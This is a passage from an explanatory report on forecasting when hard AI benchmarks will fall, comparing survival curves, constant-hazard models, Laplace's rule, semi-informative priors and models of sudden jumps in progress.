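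With so few cases, the estimates are rough. The usual 95% confidence interval for the median, based on Greenwood's formula for the variance of the curve, runs from 13 to 38 months. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the falls as independent, and two models produced four of the thirteen. OpenAI's o3 preview passed 85% on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 on the same day, and GPT-6 Astra accounts for two more falls in the table. The end of the curve is even less reliable, because it drops to zero at 104 months only because the last benchmark under observation, the Winograd Schema Challenge, fell.

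### Larger collections

Much bigger collections exist, but they don't record the time to a fixed threshold. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) has the largest, which covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Its results came from Papers With Code, a website where researchers logged scores, and its data end in mid-2021.

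Ott and colleagues took every series of record scores with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, some of which had several measures. A clustering algorithm then sorted the series into three groups by shape:

| Shape of the record | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

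A fifth of the series therefore showed the pattern that makes resistant benchmarks hard to forecast. This is a useful base rate for sudden progress but not for falls, because the procedure rescaled each series so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. A rise from 70% to 72% after three flat years can look the same as a rise from 5% to 90%. The clustering also had to assign every series to a group, however poor the fit. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts.

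The best-known picture of benchmark lifetimes is a chart in the Dynabench paper. Kiela and colleagues plotted scores on popular benchmarks over time, with the starting score at −1 and human performance at 0. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update from some of the same researchers, the formula for a score $X$ is

$$\frac{X - \text{human}}{|\text{start} - \text{human}|},$$

where the start is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Models took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST (handwritten digits), about six on ImageNet (photographs) and about one on GLUE, according to Meta AI's *Dynabench*.

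A forecaster can't add these lifetimes to the table above, because human level and 85% are different thresholds. Even for a single benchmark, sources may give different lifetimes. *Dynatask* (2022) puts SQuAD's time to saturation at about a year, while models took 19 months to match the human exact-match score and 27 months to reach 85% exact match. The chart also starts from the baseline in the original paper, so a weak baseline makes later progress look faster.

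The chart also has no censored cases. Models had reached human level on all six of its benchmarks, so the average lifetime leaves out any benchmark that models had not yet matched humans on. The same paper describes one, ANLI, a set of reasoning problems that people wrote specifically to fool existing models. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it. The 2023 update did include a benchmark that lagged behind the others, BIG-Bench Hard. It also covered the shift after GPT-3 toward testing models without first training them on the task, which made the curves slightly less steep.

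### First-year gains

A reference class can also consist of score gains. In 2022, after models had improved unexpectedly fast on MATH, an online commenter proposed looking at how much scores on earlier benchmarks rose in the first year after publication. The commenter's example was LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

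The score on LAMBADA rose by 2.50 in log-odds, from −2.54 to −0.04. MATH began at 6.9%, or −2.60 in log-odds. Adding the same gain gives −0.10, or a score of 47%. The best score on MATH 15 months after its launch was 50.3%.

This near-match is weak evidence for the method, because the commenter already knew how MATH had turned out and had picked an example with a large jump. Other first years were very different. The best published score on MATH was still 6.9% twelve months after launch, and nearly all of the gain came in the following three months. In the first year of ARC-AGI-1, search programs reached 20%, while in the first year of ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from low single digits to 84.6%. Collecting such cases would give a forecaster a range of first-year gains from nothing to about 80 points. That range would still be more informative than LAMBADA alone, and it would have been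 a reason to avoid a narrow forecast for MATH.

LAMBADA also shows that a first-year gain can come from a new way of setting up the problem. Researchers reached 49% by treating the task as reading comprehension, so that the system chose its answer from the words already in the passage. Extrapolating from earlier scores would have missed this gain.

### How much the choice of class matters

The fifteen benchmarks are a mixed group, and a forecaster could reasonably object that a test of pronouns from 2011 is irrelevant to a mathematics exam from 2025. Narrowing the class should make the cases more alike, but it also changes the answer. The same Kaplan-Meier calculation on three narrower classes gives:

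| Class | Benchmarks | Median lifetime (months) | Chance of a fall within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 20 | 54% |
| Launched before 2023 | 9 | 30 | 33% |
| Launched since 2023 | 6 | 13 | 100% |
| Best score under 10% at launch | 6 | 14 to 38 | 50% |

The 100% is an artefact of a single case and doesn't justify forecasting certainty. Of the benchmarks launched since 2023, only SWE-bench Verified was under observation beyond 15 months, and it fell at 20 months. In the last class (MATH, the three ARC-AGI tests, FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam), the curve reaches exactly one half at 14 months and stays there until 38, so the data are consistent with any median in between.

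Recent launches are a useful class because they faced today's models and budgets. Benchmarks that launched near zero are useful because they look most like a resistant benchmark on the day a forecaster first sees it, and designers now aim for low starting scores. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, advise launching a test when the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, and regard one that starts at 80% as already dead. SuperGLUE launched with a baseline above 70%, so its five-month lifetime may have little bearing on tests that follow this advice. But a class of six benchmarks, three of them from the same organisation, gives a very uncertain estimate.

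The data don't show which class is right, and a forecaster who tries several can pick the one that supports the answer they had in mind. Choosing the class before calculating prevents this. Forecasters can also average the curves from several classes, although they must then use judgement to set the weights. For a benchmark launched today, the estimated chance of a fall within two years ranges from one third to near certainty, depending on the class. This spread is a fairer measure of the method's uncertainty than the confidence interval around any one median.

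### Which benchmarks reach the record

All these estimates depend on which benchmarks people remember and keep scores for. In Ott and colleagues' collection, only 51% of benchmarks had results at three or more points in time. Among language datasets that first appeared there in 2018, the most popular 22% accounted for as many papers as all the others combined. Akhtar and colleagues drew many of their 60 benchmarks from developers' reports, and required these to appear in at least five reports. They acknowledge that widely adopted benchmarks may be over-represented.

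The same bias is stronger in the table of fifteen, because it consists of famous tests whose histories were already known. Popular tests attract more attempts, so they probably fall sooner. A neglected test may stand for years because nobody is trying to beat it, and such tests seldom appear in lists like this one. The table's median is therefore probably too short for an obscure benchmark, and suits a prominent one better.

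Editors can also remove cases. The annual AI Index examined about 50 benchmarks for one edition and included just over 20. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about that edition, attributes the omissions to minimal progress on most benchmarks. Many of those may have been close to their ceilings. ImageNet, for example, had gained 0.1 percentage points on a score of 91%. But the same rule would also remove a benchmark stuck at 5%, and the report would not show how long it lasted.

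A benchmark that remains in the data appears to have lasted longer than it did if the record that first passed the threshold is missing. To check the coverage of Papers With Code, Ott and colleagues took 20 datasets with 7,595 associated papers and read a random sample of 365. Fourteen of these (3.8%) reported a record that the site lacked. Scaled up to all the papers, this implies about 291 with records, against 95 on the site, so they estimated its coverage at about a third. Because the estimate rests on only fourteen papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

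Abandoned benchmarks cause a further problem for the Kaplan-Meier method, which assumes that benchmarks drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to how soon they would have fallen. If researchers stop reporting scores on tests that seem hopeless, the benchmarks that drop out are harder than those that stay, and the estimated survival curve falls too quickly.

Choosing past benchmarks because they were "resistant" creates a bias in the opposite direction. People call a benchmark resistant only after it has survived for a while, so any list of resistant benchmarks leaves out those that fell early. Two well-known examples, ARC-AGI-1 and the Winograd Schema Challenge, lasted 61 and 104 months. A forecast for a newly launched test based on their 82-month average would probably be much too long.

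Suppose a forecaster calls a benchmark resistant once it has stood for 24 months. Six of the fifteen qualify: SQuAD, MMLU, MATH, ARC-AGI-1, adversarial CIFAR-10 and the Winograd Schema Challenge. Their median lifetime from launch is 38 months, nearly twice the median for the whole table. But a benchmark had to survive its first 24 months to be in this group, so those months can't be used to estimate the risk of a fall. Counting from the 24-month mark avoids this problem. Three of the six fell within 14 months of that mark, but the next did not fall until 37 months after it.

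## Counting falls per benchmark-year

A survival curve needs a separate estimate for each age at which a benchmark might fall, and with fifteen cases, some of those estimates depend on only three or four benchmarks. A simpler model assumes that the hazard is the same at every age, so the only number to estimate is the rate of falls per benchmark-year.

This method is useful because we can count how often breakthroughs have come, even though nobody can date the next one in advance. Seismologists can't date earthquakes either, but fourteen of magnitude 8 or more struck Chile between 1906 and mid-2022. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses that count alone, with no theory of where strain is building up, to estimate a 56% chance of another before 2030.

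A forecaster who waits to see which method will work on a resistant benchmark will put the chance of a fall near zero every year, including the year it falls. A base rate avoids this mistake as long as breakthroughs keep arriving about as often as they used to.

### Thirteen falls in 38.6 benchmark-years

Suppose every benchmark has the same constant hazard $h$. A benchmark that fell at age $t$ contributes $h e^{-ht}$ to the probability of the data, and one still standing at age $c$ contributes $e^{-hc}$. Multiplying these together gives

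$$h^S e^{-hT},$$

where $S$ is now the number of falls and $T$ the total time that all the benchmarks stood (earlier these letters meant the survival function and a single lifetime). The expression is largest when $h = S/T$. A censored benchmark adds its years to $T$ and nothing to $S$.

The fifteen benchmarks in the table of lifetimes stood for a combined 463 months, or 38.6 benchmark-years, and thirteen fell. That gives a hazard of 0.34 per year, a 29% chance that a standing benchmark falls within a year, and a median lifetime of about 25 months. Leaving out the two censored benchmarks would raise the hazard to 0.44.

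The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied allow a rough check. Based on their average ages, they total about 223 benchmark-years, and 29 were saturated, or 0.13 per benchmark-year. The true saturation rate must be higher, because the total includes the years after each benchmark saturated. Saturation is also not quite the same as falling, since the study's saturation index can be high when the top models bunch together at a low score.

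Their data also cast doubt on the constant hazard. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old. A constant hazard would have to be at least 0.28 per year to saturate 43% of benchmarks before they turn two, but at most 0.16 to leave 45% unsaturated after five years. The groups are small, but a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks would produce this pattern.

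The observed hazard across the fifteen lifetimes also rose over time. Up to June 2024 there were seven falls in 31.4 benchmark-years, a hazard of 0.22 per benchmark-year. Since then there have been six in 7.2, a hazard of 0.84. If the rate had been constant, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The chance of a fall within a year is 20% at the earlier rate and 57% at the later one, so a forecast based on counting falls depends on which years are included.

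### When the rate itself is uncertain

Even if the hazard is constant, thirteen falls do not determine it exactly. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution over possible hazards and updates it on the falls observed. Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that stays the same whether time runs in months or years, and the only one with this property is proportional to $1/h$. Multiplying it by the probability of the data gives a gamma distribution for the hazard:

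$$f(h) = \frac{T^S}{\Gamma(S)}\,h^{S-1}e^{-Th}.$$

With $S = 13$ and $T = 38.6$, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.18 to 0.54 per year, which gives a 16% to 42% chance that a given benchmark falls within a year. The real uncertainty is again greater, because the falls are not independent. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker recalls that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were already saturated when OpenAI's o1 came out.

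For a known hazard, the chance of no fall during the next $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives

$$P(\text{no fall in } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-ht} f(h)\,dh = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}.$$

This curve has a much longer tail than the exponential. The table compares three forecasters whose best estimate is one fall every three years but who have seen different amounts of data:

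| Chance of still standing after | Rate known exactly | 13 falls in 39 years | 1 fall in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| 5 years | 19% | 21% | 38% |
| 10 years | 3.6% | 5.1% | 23% |
| 20 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13% |

The three forecasts hardly differ for the first year. They separate later because surviving for a decade is evidence that a benchmark's hazard was low all along. The formula implies a hazard of $S/(T+t)$, which declines as the benchmark ages even though each possible hazard is constant. With only one observed fall, the tail is so heavy that the average waiting time is infinite.

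Uncertainty about the rate therefore gives the waiting time a fat tail toward long waits. It also slightly lowers the chance of a fall in the next year, so it is not a reason to expect sudden falls.

### Using only the benchmark's own record

A forecaster who distrusts every list of other benchmarks can instead use the age of the benchmark being forecast. But that benchmark has not fallen, so $S = 0$ and the formula above gives a probability of 1 that it never will.

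The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and considered every value of that chance equally likely at the outset. After $S$ successes in $N$ trials, his *rule of succession* puts the chance of success on the next trial at

$$\frac{S+1}{N+2}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a benchmark will fall in the next trial as the observed frequency of falls after adding two imaginary trials, one success (a fall) and one failure. A benchmark that has stood for four yearly trials therefore has a one-in-six chance of falling in the fifth. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a benchmark that has survived $N$ trials a chance of $(N+1)/(N+n+1)$ of surviving $n$ more.

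The result of Laplace's rule depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region with no earthquakes in the past ten years and ask for the chance of another quiet decade. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives 2/3, or 67%. If a trial is a year, it gives 11/21, or 52%. The two calculations start from different priors. Before any data, the chance of an earthquake in the first decade is 50% with decades as trials and 91% with years.

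Their solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter. With $d$ trials per year, $T$ years of survival and $t$ years ahead, the chance of survival is

$$\frac{dT+1}{d(T+t)+1} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{T}{T+t} = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1} \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

The limit no longer depends on the unit of time. It equals the gamma formula with $S = 1$, so it amounts to adding one virtual success to a record that has none. For consistency, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the virtual success whenever the observation period is fixed in advance, which makes the exponent $-(S+1)$. If the period starts at the first success, as in the Chilean example, that success carries no information about the rate, and leaving it out offsets adding the virtual one. For the fifteen benchmarks, the virtual success raises the chance of a fall within a year from 28% to 30%.

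The same formula comes from an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime. The fraction of its lifetime that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it is $T$ years old, it will last at least $t$ more years exactly when that fraction is at most $T/(T+t)$, which has probability $T/(T+t)$.

ARC-AGI-1 had stood for 4.6 years in June 2024. The chance of a fall within six months was therefore

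$$\frac{0.5}{4.6+0.5} = 9.8\%.$$

Up to the same month, the table of lifetimes shows seven falls in 31.4 benchmark-years, which gives almost the same answer, 10.5%. The o3 preview passed 85% that December, without a cost limit.

The assumption that people ask at a random moment is doubtful, because they ask about benchmarks at particular times. According to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about forecasting general AI, more people become interested in such a question as the event approaches. If their number grows exponentially, the typical person asks only one doubling time before the event. Many people asked about ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024 because ARC Prize had just opened its contest, which also increased the effort to beat the benchmark. Interest can also peak at launch, in which case most people ask early in the benchmark's life.

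Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that an event will never happen, however long it has gone without happening (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932 that gives this claim some probability. The difference matters when faulty questions put the highest achievable score below the threshold, so that the benchmark can never fall.

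### Young benchmarks

The time-invariant rule gives a benchmark that has stood for one month a 50% chance of falling in the next month and a 92% chance of falling within the next year. But none of the fifteen benchmarks fell in its first two months, and only a third fell within 13 months. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

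*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the same fault when Laplace's rule is used to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. This optimism carries over into every later estimate, so a later start does not remove it. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

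Davidson replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, which the forecaster chooses from reference classes or common sense. If this is $1/N$, then after $n$ failed trials the chance of success on the next one is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v},$$

where $v$ is the number of virtual successes and controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With $v=1$, a first-trial probability of 1/100 drops to 1/150 after 50 failures, while with $v=10$ it drops only to 1/105. Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$, $v=1$. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses some outside information but nothing about how close researchers are to success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

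With $v=1$, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first $N-1$ trials. The median lifetime on the survival curve is 20 months, so for a new benchmark a forecaster can use monthly trials and set $N$ to 21, which gives a 4.8% chance that it falls in the first month. With $N$ set this way, the choice of time unit hardly matters, because a shorter unit comes with a smaller first-trial probability.

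The table gives the chance of a fall within the next twelve months for benchmarks of different ages. The last column comes from the Kaplan-Meier curve for the fifteen lifetimes:

| Age (months) | Time-invariant rule | Semi-informative prior | Constant hazard | Fifteen lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 36% | 29% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 34% | 29% | 47% |
| 12 | 50% | 27% | 29% | 47% |
| 24 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 33% |
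| 36 | 25% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| 60 | 17% | 13% | 29% | 33% |

The time-invariant rule does badly for the youngest benchmarks but surprisingly well for those between one and three years old, given that it uses no data from the table of lifetimes. The match at 36 months is based on only four benchmarks, one of which fell, and the 33% at 60 months is one of three. The semi-informative prior corrects the error at one month but is too low at nearly every later age, even though its one free parameter came from these same lifetimes.

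It is too low because the hazard in Davidson's formula is highest at launch and only declines, whereas eight of the thirteen falls came when the benchmark was five to twenty months old, six of them in the second year. Davidson also analysed models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In those models the chance of success starts very low, peaks and then slowly declines, which looks more like the benchmark data.

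A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's method, objects that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. This objection is serious for AGI but weaker for a benchmark, which has a launch date and many predecessors whose first months are on record.

### When to start counting

Both the time-invariant rule and Davidson's version need a date from which failure counts as evidence. For ARC-AGI-1 the launch in November 2019 is the obvious choice. But few people worked on it in its early years, and a forecaster could argue that failures before modern chatbots reveal little about the chance of success after them. The table shows the chance, as of June 2024, of a fall within six months. The semi-informative column uses a median lifetime of 30 months, which is what the table of lifetimes would have given at that date:

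| Count starts at | Months of failure | Time-invariant rule | Semi-informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2019 | 55 | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 19 | 24% | 11% |
| ARC Prize's contest, June 2024 | 0 | 100% | 17% |

The time-invariant rule fails if the count starts on the day of the forecast. Setting a first-trial probability makes the start date matter less, because the forecast no longer depends only on the failures. Davidson found the same for AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%, but with 1/1000 the chance is 1.5% for both start dates.

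Another response is to count effort instead of years. Davidson also defined trials by growth in researcher-years and in training compute. Both have grown quickly, so more trials fit into each coming year, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The equivalent for benchmarks would be falls per serious attempt, but nobody appears to have collected those counts. Years in which nobody tried to beat a benchmark add to $T$ and make the hazard look lower than it would be if people were seriously trying.

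### A test on mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures have long records and, like resistant benchmarks, can stand for years and then fall to a new idea. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate a survival curve for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, including those still open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely, which supports a constant hazard of about 1 in 170 per year. Bergal warns that the sample contains only remembered conjectures. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and especially hard ones may be more famous.

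Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, set up a test that runs forward in time. He listed 206 open conjectures and gave each a chance of resolution that depended only on its age, with one year as a trial. He then simulated how many would be solved. Bergal's constant hazard, applied to the same number of conjectures, predicts far fewer:

| Period | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Expected at Bergal's hazard |
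|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 6.0 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 11.8 |

Sempere planned to count the solved conjectures after three, five and ten years. The three-year date has passed, but no result appears to have been published.

One reader objected that Laplace's rule has no units, so counting in months instead of years should change the predictions. The change is small for old conjectures. A conjecture that has stood for 20 years has a 4.5% chance of resolution in the next year with yearly trials, 4.7% with monthly trials and 4.8% under the time-invariant rule. But for a conjecture posed today, the chance within a year is 50% with yearly trials and 92% with monthly ones. If 50% seems too high for the first year, Sempere suggests adding imaginary failures, the same correction Davidson makes.

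The test may no longer separate the two methods, because the rate at which conjectures are resolved seems to have changed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see recent AI results, including solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, as a phase transition. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, accepting only machine-checkable proofs or disproofs. The best model settled 147 of them. At Bergal's hazard rate, about three would be resolved in a year. Part of the gap arises because most of the 492 are probably easier and less studied than the famous conjectures in Bergal's sample. But if similar systems resolve many of Sempere's conjectures, a count above the constant-hazard forecast would show that the old rate had stopped applying, not that Laplace's rule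 had the right rate.

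## Giving sudden jumps more probability

Counting past falls does not use a benchmark's own scores. To use those scores, a forecaster can centre the forecast on the trend line and put more probability on results far above it.

The best argument for this combination is that the trend is usually about right. Most years bring no breakthrough method, and a forecaster who shifts the whole forecast upward to allow for one will overshoot in those years. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks in trend are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But nobody knows in advance which year will bring a break. Widening the tails leaves the median unchanged and gives more probability to a score far above the trend, the outcome that matters for a resistant benchmark.

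### Changing the curve

The simplest way to widen the tails is to replace the normal curve around the trend with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose a fall requires a score three standard deviations above the trend. The normal curve gives this a chance of 0.13%, about 1 in 740. The t-distribution gives it 2.9%, about 1 in 35, if the forecaster uses the old standard deviation as the new curve's scale. But a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 1.73 scale units, so this curve is wider overall as well as heavier in the tails. Shrinking it to the same standard deviation as the normal curve reduces the 2.9% to 0.7%:

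| Distance above the trend | Normal | Student t, same scale | Student t, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Which t-distribution to use depends on why the forecaster is abandoning the normal curve. The "same scale" column is correct for a forecaster who has estimated the size of normally distributed shocks from four past changes, as in Farmer and Lafond's basic model. A forecaster who knows the standard deviation well but thinks extreme shocks are unusually common should use the last column.

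Farmer and Lafond also simulated progress with fat-tailed yearly shocks. The fat tails increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons, because the sum of many independent shocks approaches a normal distribution. Fat-tailed shocks therefore matter most for the chance that a benchmark will fall in the next year or two.

Neither t-distribution helps much with a benchmark stuck near zero, because both measure jumps in multiples of past scatter, and a benchmark that has hardly moved has hardly any scatter. Suppose the best score is 4%, the trend adds one point a year and the usual scatter is two points. A score of 85% or more next year would be at least 40 times the usual scatter above the trend, and even the wider t-distribution gives that a chance of only about 1 in 58,000. Yet in the table of lifetimes, six benchmarks launched with a best score under 10%, and three of them fell within 14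 months.

### A model with separate jumps

The alternative is to model jumps separately. A *jump* is a rise in score far larger than the earlier trend and its usual scatter would produce. Suppose jumps arrive at a constant rate $r$ per year, so that the chance of at least one within a period $t$ is $1-e^{-rt}$. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the trend alone reaches the threshold in that period, and $q$ the chance that the score reaches it if a jump arrives. Then

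$$P(\text{fall within } t) = e^{-rt}\,p_0 + \left(1-e^{-rt}\right)q.$$

Suppose the trend alone gives a 1% chance of a fall within a year, jumps arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, and half of all jumps are large enough. The chance of a fall within the year is

$$0.819 \times 0.01 + 0.181 \times 0.5 = 9.9\%.$$

Jumps contribute 9.1 of the 9.9 percentage points. If the trend alone gave a chance of one in a million, the total would still be 9.1%. For a resistant benchmark the forecast therefore depends almost entirely on $r$ and $q$. The table keeps the trend's 1% and varies the other two:

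| Jumps per year | 10% of jumps suffice | 50% suffice | 90% suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 9.9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 20% | 36% |

The share of jumps large enough to reach the threshold depends on how far the current score is from it. Going from 33% to 85% takes a rise of 2.4 in log-odds, and going from 5% to 85% takes 4.7. The two large rises described earlier were 2.5 (LAMBADA's first year) and 1.8 (the o3 preview's first result on ARC-AGI-1). Assuming that half of all jumps are large enough is therefore reasonable for a benchmark at 33%, but at 5% it would require a typical jump nearly twice as large as LAMBADA's.

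Past falls give better evidence about the product $rq$ than about $r$ or $q$ separately. If a fraction $q$ of jumps are big enough to reach the threshold, jumps cause falls at a hazard rate of about $rq$, which is 0.1 per year in the example. One jump a year with a 10% chance of reaching the threshold gives the same hazard. The fifteen lifetimes gave 0.34 falls per benchmark-year. Ordinary progress caused some of those falls, so 0.34 is roughly the most that $rq$ could have averaged across them. To estimate $r$ and $q$ separately, a forecaster would also have to count the jumps that stopped short of the threshold.

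The trend's contribution comes from a fitted curve, and the data put some limits on $rq$, but the rest is mostly judgement. The forecaster has to decide how large a rise counts as a jump, whether a method that raises scores elsewhere would also work on this benchmark, and whether the past rate still applies. A forecaster who could recognise vulnerable benchmarks in advance would use a higher rate only for those.

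It is also doubtful that jumps occur at a constant rate. Ott and colleagues found that large gains on language benchmarks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. They also describe methods spreading between fields, such as the transformer, a neural-network design that spread from language processing to computer vision. If jumps come in bursts, a constant rate is too high in quiet years and too low during a burst. One new method could also cause several benchmarks to fall at about the same time.

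### Fat tails in size and in waiting time

A fat tail in the size of jumps makes early falls more likely. Consider two distributions of jump size, both with a median of 1.5 in log-odds. One is exponential, so very large jumps quickly become rare. The other has a fat tail, in which the chance of a jump larger than $x$ is $(1+x/3.62)^{-2}$. The table gives the chance that a single jump takes a benchmark to 85%:

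| Best score now | Rise needed (log-odds) | Exponential sizes | Fat-tailed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.4 | 32% | 36% |
| 5% | 4.7 | 12% | 19% |
| 1% | 6.3 | 5% | 13% |

The tail of the jump-size distribution matters most for benchmarks furthest from falling. With 0.2 jumps a year, a benchmark at 1% has about a 1% chance of falling to a jump within a year if jump sizes are exponentially distributed, and 2.4% if they are fat-tailed.

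A fat tail in waiting times has the opposite effect and makes an early jump less likely, just as it made an early fall less likely. If the forecaster knows that jumps arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of seeing none for twenty years is 1.8%. If the forecaster is unsure of the rate and gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, that chance rises to 20%, while the chance of a jump in the first year drops from 18.1% to 16.7%.

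### How often technologies jump

The largest collection of technological jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new record reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is more than ten years, large if it is at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departs from it.

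AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how common they are in similar trends. Its two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years. The image recognition trend included AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep learning boom, but only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

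At 0.001 jumps a year, the chance of a fall in the worked example is 1.05%, barely above the trend's 1%. This is a weak case against widening the tails, because the rate does not transfer well to benchmarks. On a benchmark whose log-odds rise by 0.78 a year, an overnight leap from 5% to 85% is worth only six years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it even as substantial. The o3 preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 was worth about eleven years at the benchmark's earlier pace, far short of a century. The chess record's 2007 jump, worth a little over five years, was also too small to count as substantial.

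The estimated chance of a jump also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per new record. Some of the trends cover centuries or millennia with few records, which lowers the yearly rate. AI Impacts also reports that about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. For a benchmark with four new records a year, that implies a 5.5% chance of such a jump each year, more than fifty times the rate from counting by year. Both estimates come from the same data, so the evidence supports almost any rate between them for a benchmark with frequent new records.

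The count excludes benchmarks at exactly zero. They have no earlier rate of progress, so any gain would equal infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts treats such first steps separately. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that first steps seldom matter much, because an important new capability would usually also show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving. That may be true of the economy but offer little help with a particular test, where the question is when the score will leave zero and how far it will rise.

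The historical cases also show that steady progress can produce jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the 1919 jump in the transatlantic speed record this way. Ships held the record while planes became faster but could not yet fly far enough to compete. Once planes could cross the Atlantic, the record reflected years of gains in speed all at once. Grace thinks an observer of rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles, since any missile that flies that far unpowered must be very fast. A benchmark that requires several skills at once could jump in the same way if one missing skill hid progress in the others.

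The size of a jump depends on the curve chosen for the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s represented about 400 years of progress on an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years on a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates toward a vertical line and fits the data on warships better. Jumps can also change the trend that follows. After a superconductor broke the temperature record in 1987, progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The simple jump model assumes that the old slope continues, so it would underestimate progress after such an event.

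### A sample chosen without looking for jumps

AI Impacts chose its trends for their jumps. Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of technological histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever had a jump. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18, and called 12 of the jumps big. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

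These shares cover each technology's whole history, but a forecaster needs a yearly rate. Among technologies with a big jump, Sempere found that the first came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology's start if that was later, which implies a rate of about 1% a year. Only about one technology in ten has a large and robust jump, so the rate for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having such a jump to 30% and the yearly rate, if it does have one, to 2%, but said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way.

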